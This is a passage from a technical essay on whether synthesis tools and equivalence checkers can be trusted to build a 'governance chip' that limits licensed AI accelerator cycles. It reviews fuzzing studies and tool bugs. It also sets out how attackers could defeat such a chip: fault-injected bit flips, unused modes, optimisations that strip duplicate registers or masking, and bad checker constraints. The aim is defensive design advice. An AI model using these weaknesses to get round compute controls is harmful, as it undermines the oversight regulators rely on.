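Here `1'b1` is a one-bit constant with the value 1. To compare it with `w1`, the tool has to widen it to two bits before applying the minus sign. The constant is unsigned, so the new bit should be 0, but Vivado copied the leading bit instead.

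| | Correct | Vivado |
|---|---|---|
| The constant, widened to two bits | 01 | 11 |
| After the minus sign | 11 | 01 |
| `r1` switches on when `w1` is | 11 | 01 |

The netlist therefore responds to the wrong input. Nothing in the design switches `r1` off again, so a single 01 on the input leaves the register permanently wrong. Xilinx confirmed the bug.

Suppose a tool makes such an error in a governance chip with a miniature run gate, which has a one-bit grant and a two-bit budget. The regulator grants one cycle, but the resulting circuit widens 1 to binary 11, which is 3. The proof still holds for the Verilog, where u + b = g, but the chip starts with b = 3 and g = 1 and breaks the rule E ≤ G in the second cycle it runs. In a 64-bit budget, the same mistake would set every bit to 1, giving the same 390-year allowance as a budget that wraps round.

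This example is only an illustration, since the actual bug appeared in a comparison inside an `if`, not when a design loaded a register. The run gate printed earlier would not have triggered the bug, because `grant` and `budget` have the same width. The tool must widen the constant in `budget - 1` from 32 bits to 64, but the constant's leading bit is 0, so both ways of filling the new bits give the same number. Designers of a governance chip could write the whole design with explicit widths and no signed values. This takes little effort and avoids a part of the language where testers have repeatedly found bugs.

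### Undefined values

In all of these examples, the Verilog has one correct meaning and the tool gets it wrong. A simulator and a synthesis tool can also interpret the same code differently without either having a bug, because some legal Verilog has no single correct meaning.

The cause is the value `x`. In Verilog, a bit can be 0, 1, `z` (disconnected) or `x`. A simulator uses `x` for a bit whose value is unknown, such as a register that hasn't been set yet. But when a designer assigns `x` to a signal, a synthesis tool treats either 0 or 1 as acceptable and uses whichever makes the circuit smaller.

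Suppose a designer adds a two-bit operating mode to the run gate:

```verilog
case (mode)
  2'b00:   enable = (budget != 0);
  2'b01:   enable = 0;
  2'b10:   enable = test_run;
  default: enable = 1'bx;
endcase
```

The designer believes that mode 11 never occurs. In simulation, mode 11 makes `enable` unknown. The synthesis tool can use less logic by treating 11 like 10, because the circuit then only has to check the first bit of `mode` to select `test_run`. If a software error or an attacker ever puts the chip in mode 11, `test_run` will control the accelerator, even though nobody specified that behavior.

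Whether a proof covers this depends on the verification tool. In the notation used earlier, B(RTL) should contain the sequences for both choices of `x`, and the synthesis tool may legally choose either. A verification tool that allows both values will find the problem. If the tool instead replaces every `x` with 0, its proof applies only to the circuit with those values, and the synthesis tool may build a different one.

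Designers can also create undefined values without writing `x`. Herklotz and Wickerson list several ways: dividing by zero, selecting an out-of-range bit, passing a module fewer bits than it expects, using an undeclared wire, and driving one wire from two sources.

Small differences in coding style change what the simulator shows. If `licence_ok` is unknown, the simulated run gate takes the `else` branch and appears to work normally. If the designer instead writes the reload as `budget <= licence_ok ? grant : budget`, the simulator compares the two alternatives and marks every bit on which they differ as unknown. A synthesis tool will generally build the same selector from both versions, even though only the second version reveals the problem in simulation.

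Starting values are especially dangerous for a run gate. If a designer writes `reg [63:0] budget = 0;` and leaves out the reset, a simulator will still start the register at zero. According to Herklotz and Wickerson, synthesis tools should ignore such starting values under the Verilog synthesis standard, except in read-only memories, but all the FPGA tools they tested applied them, because an FPGA can power up in a known state. A company could therefore simulate its run gate, try it on an FPGA and see it work both times. An ASIC tool that follows the standard would drop the starting value, and the manufactured chip would power up with a random budget.

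It is hard to say who is at fault in these cases. One report that Zhang and colleagues sent to the Yosys developers concerned how undefined values pass through the power operator, and the developers were still investigating it when the paper appeared. For a governance chip, the simplest solution would be to ban undefined values from the design and have the verification tool prove that none can reach `enable`.

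### Testing tools with random designs

To test a synthesis tool automatically, researchers need many designs and an independent way to know the right answer for each. Most published studies differ mainly in how they get that answer.

Herklotz and Wickerson wrote a program called Verismith that generates random but legal Verilog without undefined values. It gives each design to a synthesis tool and has a solver check whether the netlist matches the Verilog for all possible inputs. When the two differ, Verismith keeps cutting parts out of the design as long as the failure remains. The median failing design shrinks to 11 lines, short enough for a person to see what went wrong. The tests used 18,000 hours of processor time. *Testing and verifying the tools of hardware design* (Wickerson, 2025) puts the number of random designs at about 100,000. The runs in the table add up to more than that,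 presumably because some designs went to several tools or versions.

| Tool | Runs | Wrong netlists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 | 27.1% |
| Yosys, development version | 51,000 | 7,224 | 14.2% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 (Xilinx's older tool) | 47,992 | 539 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 | 0% |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 | 39.5% |
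| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1, without `$signed` | 137 | 0 | 0% |

Herklotz and Wickerson sent eleven bug reports to the developers, who confirmed all of them. Seven were about wrong netlists (four from Yosys and three from Vivado) and three were about crashes. The last was about a bug in Icarus Verilog, the simulator that Verismith uses to confirm its results.

Quartus Prime was the only tool in which the test found no bugs, although the test was slightly less demanding because Herklotz and Wickerson had to turn off some of the tool's optimisations. These optimisations, such as combining multiplication with addition, produced encrypted blocks that the solver could not read. Zhang and colleagues later reported that a newer version of Quartus produced a wrong netlist, again because of sign extension. The developers already knew about the bug.

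Verismith can also miss some Yosys bugs, because it uses Yosys to translate both circuits for the solver. If Yosys misreads a piece of Verilog in the same way during synthesis and during the check, the check won't detect the mistake. Herklotz and Wickerson suggest comparing the netlist from Yosys with one from another company's tool instead.

High-level synthesis tools, which turn C programs into RTL, are easier to test because ordinary compilers can supply the right answers. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested four such tools on 6,700 random C programs, comparing the simulated hardware's output with that of the same program compiled by GCC. The failure rates were 13.7% for Bambu, 2.5% for LegUp, 1.2% for Vivado HLS and 0.4% for Intel's i++, although i++ also timed out on 540 programs. All four tools produced wrong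 hardware from valid programs. From some of the failures, the study identified at least eight separate bugs.

Vivado HLS, a high-level synthesis tool that translates C into Verilog, had a bug that made the hardware for one short program get a single bit of the answer wrong. The program shifts a number to the right twice, by one place each time. It reads the shift distances from a list of six numbers but uses only the first two, and the bug disappears if the programmer shortens the list. An engineer would probably not think of that test. Errors of this kind would matter to a governance chip if its makers wrote the licence checker in C, because that would add a translation step before the Verilog exists. Researchers have since built Vericert, a high-level synthesis tool with a correctness proof.

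In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) compared tools using TransFuzz, a program that builds random circuits with many interconnected operators and runs them in several simulators. If the outputs differ, at least one program must have processed the circuit incorrectly. They found 31 new bugs, of which 20 were mistranslations. The paper's project page lists the four open-source programs they tested: Icarus Verilog, CXXRTL, Verilator and Yosys. Only Yosys is mainly a synthesis tool and the others are simulators, so the 20 mistranslations are not all synthesis bugs. If a simulator mistranslates a design, engineers may approve a faulty run gate because its simulation looked right. Solt and Razavi are mainly concerned that an attacker could exploit mistranslations.

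Another method is to change a design in a way that should not affect its behavior. Zhang and colleagues take a random design, find the parts that never affect the output, and add or delete logic there. If the synthesized circuit then behaves differently, the tool has a bug. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they reported 15 bugs in recent versions of Yosys, Vivado and Quartus. They class 11 as wrong netlists, though elsewhere they describe one of the 11 as a crash. The developers confirmed nine as new. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound*, use a similar method in which the program learns which changes are most likely to expose bugs. They found 18 bugs in three months, ten of them new. Five years after Verismith, researchers with somewhat better generators could still find new bugs in a few months.

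In *SynFuzz*, unlike in the other studies, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) started from real designs and varied the inputs. They synthesized open-source processors and other circuits, simulated the Verilog and the netlist side by side, and looked for differences. They report seven new synthesis bugs, six in three processors and one in a circuit for RSA encryption.

The seven bugs are weak evidence about the quality of synthesis tools, because it isn't clear that the tools caused them. In the RSA circuit, two parts of the design drive the same register, which Herklotz and Wickerson exclude because it produces undefined values. The fault there may well lie in the Verilog. Saravanan and colleagues reported the bugs to the designs' maintainers, and their list gives the affected part of each design but not the synthesis tool. A buyer of a governance chip would still want to know about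 such a mismatch, because the netlist differs from the simulation whatever the cause.

### Failure rates and real chips

Vivado's 2.4% failure rate depends on how often the random generator uses a construct that triggers a bug, so it does not mean that Vivado fails on one in 42 real designs. A single bug can account for thousands of failures. After Bambu's developers fixed the bugs that Herklotz and colleagues had reported, the number of failing programs fell from 918 to 17. The researchers declined to rank the four tools by failure rate.

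A clean result has the same limits. Quartus Prime had no failures in 80,300 runs, which gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in about 27,000 designs of the kind Verismith generates. Nobody manufactures such designs, which are dense, disordered combinations of unusual operations. A typical human design is larger and tidier, and has many structures that Verismith never generates.

Random tests therefore can't tell us how often real designs are affected. Herklotz and Wickerson admit that this is hard to answer, and offer only a comment from a Xilinx user who thought one of the Vivado bugs looked "rather critical". That bug made Vivado ignore a fairly ordinary instruction to use only the last bit of a two-bit input. At least one real processor has also been affected. When Solt and Razavi tested a version of the open-source core CVA6 that Yosys had optimised, they found that synthesis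 had introduced an error in its floating-point unit.

More cases probably go unnoticed. Herklotz and Wickerson point out that engineers often skip checks after synthesis or leave them until late, and Zeng and colleagues add that engineers tend to blame the design or the hardware when something fails.

The run gate is at little risk from accidental bugs of this kind. It contains a counter, a comparison with zero and a choice between two values, as almost every chip does, so a tool that got these wrong would ruin its customers' products within weeks. The circuit that checks licence signatures is more worrying because it needs arithmetic on numbers hundreds of bits wide, with many shifts and truncations, and these operations appear repeatedly in the bug reports. At least three of the ten known Yosys bugs that Saravanan and colleagues reproduced concern the optimisation of shifts.

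Newer versions of a tool are not always safer. Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same 837 designs through four versions of Vivado (134 of them timed out). Each of the two later upgrades fixed some failures and introduced others, and the largest group of failing designs first failed in the newest version. Some C programs also failed in one version of Vivado HLS, worked in the next and failed again in the one after. The makers of a governance chip should therefore record which version they used, and they can't assume that a netlist they checked last year is still correct after an upgrade.

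The largest gap in the evidence concerns commercial ASIC tools, which would matter for most governance chips. In a small comparison in SynFuzz, Saravanan and colleagues ran the ten designs known to break Yosys through Synopsys Design Compiler and Cadence Genus, and both tools handled all ten correctly. That is mildly encouraging, but the designs were chosen only because Yosys fails on them. A fair comparison would also need designs that break Design Compiler, and there is no public list of those comparable to Yosys's open bug tracker.

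Synopsys and Cadence have far more money and more demanding customers than an open-source project, so their tools may well have fewer bugs, but outsiders have little opportunity to check. Licensing can prevent testing even of FPGA tools. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) does not cover the latest version of Quartus for this reason. Secrecy also makes bugs harder to study. Herklotz and Wickerson could study the causes of the Yosys bugs because the repairs are public, but they could not even tell whether two failures in Vivado had the same cause. Before allowing a tool to be used, a regulator could require access to the supplier's internal bug list, which would probably be more informative than another round of random tests.

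### Correct optimisations that remove protection

A synthesis tool without a single bug can still weaken a governance chip. The run gate relies on one register, and an attacker may be able to flip a bit in it with a laser pulse or a sudden change in voltage. Flipping the top bit of `budget` from 0 to 1 adds 2⁶³ cycles, or about 195 years at 1.5 GHz. The usual defence is to keep two copies and compare them:

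```verilog
assign alarm  = (budget != budget_copy);
assign enable = (budget != 0) && !alarm;
```

Both registers start at zero after reset and follow the same rules in every cycle. If an attacker changes one of them, `alarm` goes high and the gate closes and stays closed until a new licence reloads both.

The synthesis tool can remove this protection. The two registers are equal after reset, and if they are equal in one cycle they are equal in the next, so the tool can prove they are always equal by induction, the same method used to prove the run gate correct. It therefore deletes `budget_copy` and connects its wires to `budget`. The comparison now checks whether `budget` differs from itself, which is never true, so the tool replaces `alarm` with a constant 0 and deletes the comparison, leaving the original run gate with no protection.

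The tool has made no mistake, because the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every sequence of inputs. So B(netlist) = B(RTL), and the proof that E ≤ G carries over. But this equivalence assumes that every register changes only as the design specifies, and the second copy was there in case one changed by itself. Verilog has no way to express that possibility. An equivalence checker won't report a problem, because the two circuits are equivalent.

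Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor used in security chips, can run with a second copy of itself and raise an alarm if the two disagree. Its developers warn in the source code that synthesis tools are good at removing redundant logic, so they put a buffer on every input and output bit of the second copy as a barrier and instruct the tools not to remove the buffers.

State machines have a similar weakness. Suppose the licence checker has three states, stored in two bits. A careful designer adds a rule that sends the unused fourth combination to a locked state, in case an attacker forces the register into it. The tool may detect that normal operation never reaches the fourth combination, remove the rule, and let that combination lead to whichever state needs the least logic.

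Protection against side-channel attacks can fail in a less obvious way. Designers often use masking to keep a chip's power consumption from revealing its secret key. A masked chip represents a secret bit b as two bits, b₀ and b₁, each random by itself, such that b = b₀ ⊕ b₁, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR). The chip never holds b itself on any wire.

To compute the AND of two masked bits a and b, the chip needs two new bits whose XOR is ab. A standard method, which Ishai, Sahai and Wagner published in 2003, uses a fresh random bit r. One of the results is a₀b₀ ⊕ r. The other is:

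((r ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ a₁b₀) ⊕ a₁b₁

The order is important, because r hides each intermediate value. To a synthesis tool, however, this is just a formula with three AND gates, and a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁ equals a₁(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which needs one AND gate fewer. The tool can therefore rewrite it as:

r ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁(b₀ ⊕ b₁)

The change saves one gate and leaves the output the same for every input. But it undoes the masking, because the circuit now contains a wire that carries b₀ ⊕ b₁, which is the secret bit b.

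Engineers prevent such changes with directives that tell the tool to leave part of a design alone. In Vivado, a designer can write `(* DONT_TOUCH = "true" *)` in front of the second budget register. AMD suggested the same directive to Cosgrove and colleagues to avoid the bug in its reprogrammable tables. Yosys has the `keep` attribute, and Design Compiler has the `set_dont_touch` command. Design Compiler also has a milder setting, `size_only`, which lets the tool choose a stronger or weaker version of a gate but not remove it. Other directives stop the tool from merging logic across a module's boundary, or preserve a state machine's recovery rules.

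Directives have their own weaknesses. Each tool has its own names for them, and many silently ignore an attribute they don't recognise, so a design that is safe in Vivado may lose its second register in Yosys. The placement and routing software also has to follow the directive. Engineers have to mark the right parts of the design, and protecting both budget registers doesn't protect the comparison, because a tool that detects the registers are equal could still set `alarm` to 0. Cosgrove and colleagues also suspect that a tool unable to apply its usual optimisations may use less-tested ones instead.

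Some tools also merge registers that always hold opposite values, so storing the second copy with every bit inverted does not reliably preserve it. A stronger approach is to ensure that the tool cannot prove the copies are equal, for example by loading them from separate input pins. The tool must treat the two pins as if they could carry different values, even if the same source outside the block drives both.

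Engineers should check the synthesized netlist. The protected run gate needs 128 flip-flops for its two budgets, so a netlist with 64 has lost one of them. Engineers can also test the protection directly by simulating the final netlist, flipping one bit in one of the registers partway through, and confirming that `alarm` goes high. A computer could repeat this for all 128 bits in very little time.

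## Equivalence checking and its errors

The usual defence against synthesis bugs is to run an equivalence checker after synthesis. This is a separate program that tries to prove that the netlist behaves as the RTL does. Two widely used ones are Synopsys's Formality and Cadence's Conformal. If the proof is correct, no bug in the synthesis tool has changed the behaviour of this netlist, so engineers have to trust the checker rather than the synthesis tool.

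### How a checker compares two circuits

Equivalence checkers avoid comparing endless sequences of outputs by cutting both circuits at their registers. The checker first pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist, largely by name. It then treats the current value of every register as an input that could be anything, and the value the register will store next as an output. This leaves only blocks of gates with no memory. If the paired blocks always give the same results, registers that match in one cycle also match in the next. By induction, once a reset has given the paired registers the same values, the two circuits match in every later cycle.

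To compare two blocks, the checker combines them into a circuit called a miter. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. Both blocks receive the same inputs, an exclusive-or gate gives 1 if a pair of corresponding outputs differs, and an OR gate combines the results from all the pairs. The blocks are equivalent if and only if the miter's output is always 0. The checker translates the miter into a formula, adds the condition that the output is 1, and passes the formula to a SAT solver. Any solution is an input for which the blocks' outputs differ.

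For example, a run gate might have a budget of only two bits, b₁ and b₀, with `enable` defined in the RTL as b₁ OR b₀. A synthesis tool might build this as NOT (NOT b₁ AND NOT b₀), which always gives the same value, so the solver finds no input where the two differ. A bug in the tool could instead make it build b₁ OR NOT b₀.

| b₁ | b₀ | `enable` in the RTL | `enable` in the faulty netlist | Miter output |
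|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver can return 00 as a counterexample, where the budget is empty and the gate is open. It could also return 01, where the gate closes with one cycle left. If the faulty signal also controls the subtractor, a chip that has just been reset wraps from 00 to 11, counts down to 01, and stops after three unlicensed cycles. If the subtractor has its own correct copy of the signal, the budget stays at 00 and the accelerator runs indefinitely.

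The checker also has to compare the next values of b₁ and b₀, which makes three comparisons. The full run gate needs 65 comparisons, which a checker should finish in seconds.

For larger circuits, a single miter is often too hard to solve. The checker therefore feeds random inputs to both circuits and records which internal wires always agree. It then uses the solver to try to prove each matching pair equivalent, starting near the inputs. When a proof succeeds, the checker merges the two wires, which simplifies everything that depends on them. This method, called SAT sweeping, works well if the synthesis tool has left much of the structure recognisable.

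Where the RTL assigns the undefined value `x`, a checker normally accepts either 0 or 1 in the netlist. It then proves B(netlist) ⊆ B(RTL), which is all the chain from rule to chip requires. But this means the run gate with the unused operating mode would pass, even though the synthesized circuit lets `test_run` control the accelerator in that mode.

### Constraints that hide errors

A disadvantage of cutting at the registers is that the solver also checks register values that can never occur. Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*, give an example from their work at the chip company AMD and the tool supplier Mentor Graphics. A four-bit register always holds exactly one 1. The RTL outputs the register's value if it has this form and 1111 otherwise. A synthesis tool can safely leave out the second case, but the checker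 then reports a mismatch for a value such as 1011. An engineer removes this false alarm by adding a constraint that limits the check to values with exactly one 1.

Feng and colleagues then show that a bad constraint can make the checker pass a wrong circuit. They invert the netlist's output, so that it is wrong for every value the register can really hold, and add a constraint that the register is always 0000. Because the RTL and the inverted circuit both give 1111 for that value, Conformal reports that the two designs are equivalent.

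The faulty run gate could pass the same way. It matches the RTL whenever b₁ is 1, so an engineer who wrongly told the checker that the budget never falls below 2 would get a successful proof.

AMD's designers add constraints only to remove false mismatches, and they try to prove each one with a model checker. But Feng and colleagues let engineers mark some constraints as assumptions and rely on simulation to test them. Their model checker also starts from a state saved during a simulation, and they acknowledge that it can miss a real bug if they save the state too late. A governance chip's makers should publish every constraint along with the result, though they shouldn't need any for something as small as the run gate.

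### Circuits that are hard to compare

Matching becomes much harder if the synthesis tool moves registers. If it computes `enable` a cycle early and stores the result in a new flip-flop, that flip-flop has no counterpart in the RTL. The checker then needs sequential equivalence checking, which follows both circuits from a starting state and tries to prove that their outputs agree in every cycle. For the run gate, it would have to establish that the new flip-flop always equals b₁ OR b₀, after which the proof is easy. A large design may require thousands of such facts, and the checker faces the same state explosion as any other model checker. Feng and colleagues found sequential checking impractical for AMD's processors, so AMD has rules that preserve a one-to-one match between registers.

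*Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, by Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues at Synopsys and the Swiss university EPFL, explains that a sequential check can end with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The result also depends on the starting state. The paper's synthesis tool assumes that registers without a reset start at 0, then tries 1 for some of them to see whether it can remove more logic. The checker has to make the same assumptions, so its proof may not apply to the chip unless the designers give every register a reset.

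Most checkers also expect both designs to produce their outputs in the same cycle. *SE3*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, presents a checker without that restriction, because many useful optimisations change how many cycles a calculation takes.

A comparison between C and RTL must also handle this difference, because a C program has no clock. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues report in *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model* that chip companies increasingly start by writing a model in C or a related language and simulating it extensively. An engineer or a high-level synthesis tool then produces the Verilog, and someone has to check that the two agree. The makers of a governance chip might well do this for the circuit that checks licence signatures, because cryptographic algorithms often come with reference code in C. The checker must then interpret C's rules on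 number widths and conversions as well as Verilog's.

Signature checking also involves a lot of multiplication, which is difficult for SAT solvers. Multipliers contain long chains of exclusive-or gates, and a chain's output is unknown until every input is known, so the solver can't rule out many cases at once. According to Chen and colleagues, modern solvers cannot prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers match. Another method, which in effect computes the whole truth table, takes four minutes. But its memory use doubles with each additional input, and in their tests it failed on all circuits with more than 32 inputs. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that chooses between the two methods for each pair of wires. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than the open-source checker ABC. Two unrelated 256-bit multipliers would have 512 inputs,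 so engineers would need to keep their internal structures similar or use a theorem prover.

Engineers often mark a memory, an analogue circuit or a purchased block as a black box, so that the checker ignores what is inside. Altera, which makes FPGAs, notes in its instructions for Conformal that the software compares only the interfaces of black boxes. If the signature circuit is a black box, the comparison shows that its wires go to the right places, but not whether it accepts forgeries. AMD does not allow black boxes in the comparison it requires before tape-out.

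The comparison usually leaves out scan mode as well, because engineers fix the test inputs at their normal operating values to make the designs match.

A late design change can lead to another omission. Synopsys' 2019 datasheet, *Formality Equivalence Checking and Interactive ECO*, describes how Formality can save time by checking only the logic that the change affects. The sample output contains a message that verification succeeded, followed by a warning that only a subset of the points was verified. The datasheet recommends a complete run at the end, and a regulator should ask for the full log of that run.

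### Hints from the synthesis tool

Many of these comparisons would be easier if the checker knew what the synthesis tool had done. Synopsys's synthesis tool, Design Compiler, therefore writes a file of hints for Formality. According to the datasheet, the file includes changed names, altered registers and the type of multiplier the tool chose. Synopsys has also applied for a patent on a way to give a checker guidance about registers the tool has moved.

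In principle, hints do not weaken the proof. If the hint file records that the tool merged two registers, the checker can prove that they always hold the same value, which is much easier than finding the pair among thousands. If the hint is wrong, the proof fails. Synopsys claims that Formality verifies everything in the hint file "implicitly or explicitly" and that users can read the file.

The checker still has to verify every hint correctly. In the method that Testa and colleagues describe, the checker confirms each change and then replaces the original part of the reference design with the rewritten one. If it wrongly accepts one change, it will compare the rest of the netlist with a faulty reference.

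The information passed between the tools also includes assumptions. Formality's automatic setup adopts Design Compiler's assumptions about unused pins, test inputs and clock gating. Suppose Design Compiler wrongly treats the pin that carries `reset` as unused and deletes the logic behind it. If the checker makes the same assumption, it will never try an input that reveals the difference. A false assumption can therefore lead the checker to prove two different designs equivalent, whereas a false claim that two registers match should only make the proof fail.

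Engineers can't simply discard the hints, because complicated optimisations may be impossible to check without them. In the forum post *how to do formal verification on a retiming netlist and rtl*, irun2 asked for help with a 16-bit multiplier whose registers the synthesis tool had moved. Formality had rejected a hint and displayed a warning that such rejections "almost invariably" make verification fail. Geden, a marketing manager at Synopsys, writes in an article about AI chips that some proofs may never complete, which forces engineers to switch off optimisations. He adds that if proofs take too long, design teams under schedule pressure will be tempted to skip them.

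Shared code is a more serious threat to independence. If the checker and the synthesis tool use the same parser, both can misread the Verilog in the same way, and the checker will miss the mistake, just as Verismith can miss bugs in Yosys. Outsiders can't easily find out how much code one company's commercial tools share.

One solution is to use a checker from a different company. Synopsys documents its hint format, so a competitor's program could read the hints and test them itself. YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* describes an open-source checker that relies more on the user. If synthesis has re-encoded a state machine, the user can supply the new encoding, or exclude the state registers from matching and use sequential checking. The checker is built on Yosys, so it would be a poor choice for checking a netlist from Yosys but a reasonable second check on one from Design Compiler.

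The makers of a governance chip can also turn off the optimisations that require hints. Testa and colleagues tested sequential optimisations on ten commercial designs and found that they reduced area by 2.0% and power by 1.9% on average. A small guarantee processor could easily do without these savings, and each of the two states in a treaty could then run its own checker on a netlist that is easy to compare.

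### Equifuzz

Even an independent checker can have bugs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues (2024) used a random testing tool called Equifuzz to test three major commercial programs that compare C with RTL. Companies rely on such checkers' results to approve designs, and the paper quotes Synopsys marketing that promises "100% confidence". Licence terms prevented the researchers from naming the products.

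The main difficulty was knowing whether two designs were really equivalent. For arbitrary designs, the researchers would have needed another equivalence checker, which might be even less reliable. Instead, they generated programs that take no input and so always return the same number, written in SystemC, an extension of C++ for describing hardware. Equifuzz compiles and runs each program with ordinary software to get its result, writes a one-line Verilog circuit that outputs that number, and gives both to the checker. The checker should report that they are equivalent.

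Equifuzz builds each program in small steps. It might start with the number 42, convert it to a 16-bit integer, multiply it by 4 and convert the result to a fixed-point number, which has a set number of binary digits after the point. The programs that revealed bugs had 30 steps, and Equifuzz then removed steps for as long as the error remained. Every bug needed two or three steps to appear, so the suppliers had probably tested each feature by itself and missed some combinations.

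This method can directly show only that a checker rejects a correct match. When it does so, the checker also reports a wrong number as the program's return value. Pardalos and colleagues put that number into the Verilog and ran the checker again. If the checker then reported equivalence, they had shown that it was unsound.

One of the bugs involves converting −1 from a fixed-point number, with eight bits before the binary point and two after it, to an eight-bit integer. The conversion should drop the fraction from 11111111.00 and leave 11111111. One checker instead kept the last eight of the ten bits, 11111100, and accepted a circuit with that output as correct. Another checker accepted the integer 1 as equivalent to the floating-point number 1.0, although the two have different bits and the checker's documentation promised a bit-by-bit comparison.

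The researchers found 16 bugs in nine months of testing:

| What the checker did | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Checker 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong result for a valid program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted an invalid program | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Rejected a correct match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gave an error message for a valid program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The nine bugs in the first two rows are unsound. When the researchers wrote the paper, the suppliers of the first two checkers had confirmed all 12 bugs in their tools, but the third supplier had confirmed none. The abstract gives lower figures, seven unsound bugs and five others, because it counts only confirmed bugs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) writes that the suppliers have since confirmed and fixed the bugs, but doesn't say how many.

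The researchers also compared Equifuzz with Csmith and YARPGen, two established generators of random C programs, running each for 24 hours on the second checker. With programs of 30 steps, Equifuzz triggered 789 wrong rejections in 8,654 runs, though many of these probably have the same cause. Csmith triggered at most 13 and YARPGen at most 1.

Pardalos and colleagues did not test checkers that compare RTL with a netlist, so we can't infer from their results how reliable Formality or Conformal is at that task. They also tested only programs without inputs, which barely exercised the solver's ability to reason about all possible inputs. The bugs they describe in detail all arose when a checker interpreted the SystemC or compared different types of number. A checker for RTL and netlists has to interpret Verilog's equally awkward rules on widths and signs, so it could plausibly have similar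 bugs.

An unsound checker does harm only if the design also contains an error that the checker misses. This should be rare if the two mistakes are independent. But an engineer could make the same sort of mistake as the fixed-point bug when writing the RTL, and the checker would then pass it. The checker could even lead an engineer to introduce the error. Given correct RTL, it would report a mismatch, and Pardalos and colleagues point out that users normally blame their own code for unexpected results, so an engineer might change the correct circuit to match the checker's wrong answer.

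Donaldson, who helped develop Equifuzz, says he is not entirely convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. His doubt seems reasonable for ordinary chips, which companies also simulate and test in many other ways. His view is less reassuring for a governance chip, because an attacker who knows of a soundness bug can design a circuit to exploit it. Using two unrelated checkers would make such an attack harder, and researchers are also developing a checker called Vera with its own correctness proof.

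### What an equivalence proof leaves out

Even a perfect checker compares only the settled values of signals. When the two-bit budget falls from 10 to 01, `enable` should stay high. But if b₁ falls slightly before b₀ rises, both bits are briefly 0 and `enable` drops. Since `enable` controls the accelerator's clock, the drop could cut a clock pulse short and make the accelerator store wrong values. Designers normally add a latch to block these drops, and they use timing software, not the equivalence proof, to find signals that arrive late.

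Equivalence checking also does not detect leakage. The rewritten masking circuit that put a secret bit on a wire would pass, because its outputs were correct for every input. So would a netlist with extra flip-flops that switch according to the secret key but don't affect any output. The checker may list these flip-flops as unmatched, but an engineer who looks only at the final result will miss them.

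The proof won't reveal the loss of the run gate's second budget register either, but engineers can search for `budget_copy` in the hint file, where the synthesis tool records merged registers.

Finally, the RTL may be wrong. If Intel had compared a netlist of the Pentium's divider with RTL that contained the same five bad table entries, the two would have matched. Comparing the RTL with a C model helps only if the C model is right. Donaldson makes the same point about formal proofs in general, and recommends reviewing and testing the specification, including with random inputs. For the run gate, a few simulated licence renewals would show the regulator and the buyer that unused cycles disappear. They could then decide whether they want that before anyone proves that the netlist does the same.

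## Compilers with proofs and results that can be rechecked

An equivalence checker removes the synthesis tool from the trusted base, but engineers must then trust the checker, which is also a large program. They can avoid this in two ways. They can prove a tool correct once, for every possible input, or they can have an untrusted tool write a certificate for each result, which is a record of a proof that a small separate program can recheck. Either way, they still have to trust something, but it can be much smaller than a commercial synthesis tool.

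### Proving a tool once

To prove a synthesis tool correct, its makers show that for every RTL file, if the tool produces a netlist, then B(netlist) ⊆ B(RTL). This theorem allows the tool to give up on some files, or even on all of them, but not to produce a wrong netlist without warning. If an engineer has also proved that every sequence in B(RTL) obeys the rule E ≤ G, the two theorems together show that every sequence in B(netlist) obeys it too.

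Results from ordinary tools are harder to combine. Lööw argued in *Lutsig* (2021) that two tools can each work perfectly and still not fit together, because they may interpret the same Verilog differently. A theorem prover will combine two proofs only if they use the same definition of Verilog. The final theorem mentions only the netlist and the specification, so it would still be true if that definition were wrong.

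*Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (Braibant and Chlipala, 2013) presents an early compiler of this kind for Fe-Si, a small language that simplifies Bluespec. A Fe-Si program describes what happens at each clock tick as a single action, and if a condition in the action fails, none of its changes to the registers take effect. The compiler translates Fe-Si into a simple register-transfer language. Braibant and Chlipala defined both languages in Coq, each with a function that computes the next contents of every register from the current contents, and proved that compilation preserves the program's behaviour. The proof ends at the register-transfer language, after which an unproved program prints the circuit as Verilog and an ordinary synthesis tool turns the Verilog into gates.

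Lutsig, which Lööw proved correct in HOL4, starts from Verilog and gets further. His main theorem covers any successful run of Lutsig's proven part. It assumes that the Verilog and the netlist receive the same inputs for any number of cycles, and that the Verilog never runs into an error, such as reading beyond the end of an array. The netlist then also runs without an error, and each register on a list supplied by the designer ends with the same value in both. Designers therefore also have to prove that their Verilog never runs into such an error.

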